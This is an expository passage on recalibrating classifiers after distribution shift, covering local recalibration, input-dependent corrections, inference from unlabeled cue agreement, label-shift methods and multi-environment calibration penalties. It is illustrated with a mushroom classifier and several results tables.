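Recalibrating a model on labels from a different environment can worsen its calibration. When Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature on one set of medical exam questions and applied it to diagnostic cases, the ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.112. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), recalibrating predictions of advertisement clicks on recent data from the same system also worsened calibration in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the run. In one period, the predictions were too low on the recent data but too high on the following day, so the correction raised predictions that were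 already too high.

*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) compared samples of 25, 50 and 100 labels for models that detect emotions in text. On one dataset, about 50 random labels did almost as well as all the available labels. On another, small samples often contained no examples of a rare emotion, but 25 labels were nearly enough when the sample was guaranteed to include some. On a third, more labels made little difference, apparently because the formula could not correct the remaining error, as with the mushroom classifier's temperature.

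When labels are scarce, pooling them across related tasks can help. Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, studied a model that answers many yes-or-no questions, each with its own relation between reported and true probability. They proved that the shape these relations share can be learned from all the labels together, but each question's departure from it can be learned only from that question's own labels. With 300 questions and 16 labels each, the expected squared error is on the order of 0.16 for a question recalibrated from its own labels alone and 0.0035 for the shared shape. Learning how far one question lies above or below that shape adds at most about 0.06. The result assumes that a higher reported probability never means a lower true one, which may not hold when several cues become misleading at once.

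Local recalibration raises the reference class problem again, because someone has to decide which cases count as local. *Against reflexive recalibration* points out that researchers have not agreed on how to decide this, and that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. A correction fitted on a whole country can be wrong for every hospital in it, even if it is right on average.

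### Corrections that depend on the input

A correction that uses the input as well as the confidence can adjust two equally confident answers differently. Li and colleagues proposed such a method, operational calibration, in 2019. They used a Gaussian process to estimate how far confidence was off for each input, assuming that inputs with similar internal features need similar corrections. The process also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which guides the choice of inputs to label next. In some difficult tasks, the method eliminated 71 to 97 percent of the errors made with confidence above 0.9. It needed about a tenth as many labels as retraining needed to start working.

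For the classifier that uses color and smell, this method could learn to lower confidence only for mushrooms with visible color. It would fail if the network's features no longer distinguished those mushrooms from the ones without visible color.

A simpler option is to fit a separate temperature for each known condition. In Walsh's *Audited calibration under regime shift as a computational test of support-structured broadcast* (2026), a simulated judge must decide whether a hidden state is 0 or 1. Two sensors report the state plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. In 30 percent of trials, the second sensor's noise rises to 2.0, which lowers its validity from 0.76 to 0.60, but the judge keeps weighing both sensors equally. If the judge's confidence is below 0.8, it takes another pair of readings before answering. The table covers only the trials with the noisy sensor.

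| Calibration | ECE | Took more readings (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 22.6 | 71.6 |
| One temperature for all trials | 0.129 | 42.4 | 73.4 |
| One temperature per condition | 0.008 | 81.8 | 75.0 |

One temperature per condition works here because the noise makes all the judge's log odds too large by the same factor, about 4.6. Changing the temperature corrects the judge's confidence but not its use of the cues. With one pair of readings, the judge is right in 68 percent of the noisy trials whatever the calibration, while the good sensor alone would be right in 76 percent. Walsh also told the judge which condition applied in each trial, which a deployed model would have to infer.

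### What unlabeled inputs can show

Labels are often slow or expensive to get, while inputs arrive for free. They can reveal a cue's new validity if another cue has stayed the same. Let s be the validity of the stem, v that of color and a the share of mushrooms on which they agree. If the two cues are independent given the label, then

2a − 1 = (2s − 1)(2v − 1).

With s fixed at 0.75, this gives v = 2a − 0.5. Agreement of 70 percent means color's validity is 0.90, as in the training wood. If agreement falls to 50 percent, color's validity is 0.50. An estimate from a thousand unlabeled mushrooms would have a standard error of about 0.03. The classifier can then set color's weight to zero, follow the stem and report 0.75 confidence, which is correct. In the third wood, agreement falls to 30 percent and the formula gives 0.10. Without using any labels, reversing color's weight there would raise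 accuracy from 10 to 90 percent.

The calculation relies entirely on the stem. If the stem had become useless and color had not, the two cues would also agree 50 percent of the time. If both cues reversed, so that the stem's validity was 0.25 and color's was 0.10, they would still agree 70 percent of the time and every combination of stem and color would be as common as before, so the inputs would not reveal the change. The classifier's mean confidence would still be 0.90, but it would be right 10 percent of the time.

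Selection can also make the formula give the wrong correction. If foragers in the training wood bring mostly mushrooms whose cues conflict, someone who mistook this selection for a reversal of the color cue and corrected for it would lower accuracy from 81 to 19 percent.

A third cue can help identify which cue has changed. If stem and smell still agree as often as they used to, but color now agrees with each only half the time, color has probably changed. But agreement rates would not reveal a reversal of all three cues together, because every rate would stay the same.

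Methods for label shift, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), use unlabeled data to estimate the new label frequencies. In the mushroom example, if 26 percent of caps have the "poisonous" color and the validity of color is still 0.90 for both kinds of mushroom, then 20 percent of the mushrooms are poisonous. If color had become less reliable, the estimate would be wrong.

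*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model that gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions, as a detector of misbehavior by AI systems. The ECE was 0.047 across all the benchmarks pooled together, but the median within a single benchmark was 0.168, mostly because the predicted rates of misbehavior did not match the actual ones. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the median F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.706. Label-shift correction without labels, though it seems suited to a mismatch in rates, lowered the score to between 0.571 and 0.690, depending on the variant. Using ten labels to choose a better threshold instead raised it to 0.793.

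Another approach, in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), uses a second model that is assumed to be approximately calibrated. Some such assumption is unavoidable without labels from the new environment. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that if any kind of shift is possible, old labels and new inputs do not determine how a classifier scores the correct labels in the new environment. A labeled sample from that environment can be used to estimate this, but the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

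### Calibration in every training environment

All these repairs begin after the shift, but one could instead train a model beforehand to avoid cues whose validity changes. Improving calibration within one environment doesn't teach a model to avoid them. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce overconfidence by keeping a network's predictions close to those from an earlier, better calibrated stage of its training. The mushroom classifier is already perfectly calibrated in its training wood, so it has no overconfidence there for this method to remove.

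In 2021, Wald and colleagues proposed training a model to be calibrated in several environments at once. Suppose the classifier learns from equal numbers of mushrooms in two woods, where color has validities of 0.90 and 0.60 and the stem has a validity of 0.75 in both. In the combined data, color also has a validity of 0.75, so the cues get equal weight. The table gives the probability of the answer indicated by color, except in the last row, where it gives the probability of the answer indicated by the stem.

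| Classifier | Stem and color | Reported probability | Share correct, color at 0.90 | Share correct, color at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | agree | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Both cues | disagree | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Stem only | all | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The classifier that uses both cues is calibrated on the combined data but not in either wood alone. The classifier that uses only the stem is calibrated in both woods, and would be in any wood where the stem keeps its validity. In the first wood, where the color shortcut works, the stem classifier is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a classifier that follows color. In the second wood it loses no accuracy, because the stem is the better cue there.

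Wald and colleagues add a penalty for miscalibration in each environment to the usual training loss. The penalty compares pairs of answers with similar confidence and grows when their errors go in the same direction. It is zero only if the model is calibrated in every environment. A model that always reports 0.50 would also be calibrated in both woods, so the usual loss is still needed to keep the model informative. The penalty must also be strong enough to outweigh the benefit of using color, because dropping color raises the average log loss over the two woods from 0.463 to 0.562.

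Their main theorem concerns a linear classifier with two groups of features. Given the label, all features are normally distributed. The stable features have the same distribution in every environment, while the means and covariances of the d unstable ones may change. If the classifier is calibrated in more than 2d environments that differ enough from one another, its weights on all the unstable features must be zero. With ten unstable features, the theorem needs at least 21 environments. It also assumes unlimited data and exact calibration. Wald and colleagues treat it more as motivation for their method than as a full justification.

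Tests of the idea used real data and included ordinary networks. One task was to recognize land use in satellite images, and another was to recognize tumors in images of tissue.

| Method | Satellite images, worst unseen region (% correct) | Tissue slides, unseen hospital (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.6 | 66.7 |
| Recalibration on all environments pooled | 33.1 | 71.2 |
| Recalibration for the worst environment | 37.2 | 71.2 |
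| Calibration penalty | 44.2 | 75.8 |

The satellite results support the method well, since pooled recalibration barely raised accuracy there. On the tissue slides, half of the gain came from pooled recalibration, which doesn't require calibration in each hospital. Accuracy on the slides also varied widely between the four training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for ordinary training. These figures measure accuracy in new environments, not calibration. Yoshida and Naganuma's later tests on Colored MNIST did measure calibration, but for variants of invariant risk minimization.

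On Colored MNIST, Wald and colleagues trained 300 networks in different ways and found a correlation of −0.92 between average ECE in the training environments and accuracy in the test environment, where the relationship between color and label is reversed. Networks that were better calibrated in the training environments therefore tended to be more accurate after the reversal. The penalty used in a common version of invariant risk minimization was less predictive, with a correlation of −0.59 with test accuracy.

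When base rates differ, the penalty can apply even to a classifier that uses only the stable cue. If half of the mushrooms are poisonous in one wood and a fifth in another, a mushroom whose stem points to "poisonous" is poisonous 75 percent of the time in the first and 43 percent in the second. A classifier that uses only the stem is therefore miscalibrated in at least one wood.

The method also requires the shortcut's validity to vary across the training environments. If color has a validity of 0.90 in both training woods, the original two-cue classifier and the stem-only classifier are both calibrated in each wood. The penalty is then zero for both, and training selects the two-cue classifier because its ordinary loss is lower. Adding ten more woods where color has the same validity would not change this, just as gathering in many places would not better prepare a forager for California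 if the poisonous look-alike grew in none of them.

Slight variation in a cue's validity between environments is of little use in practice. If color's validity is 0.90 in one wood and 0.88 in the other, a classifier trained on both has an ECE of only about 0.009 in each. With a few hundred mushrooms per wood, nobody could distinguish an error that small from chance. A penalty would also have to be very strong for such a small error to make the classifier stop using color.
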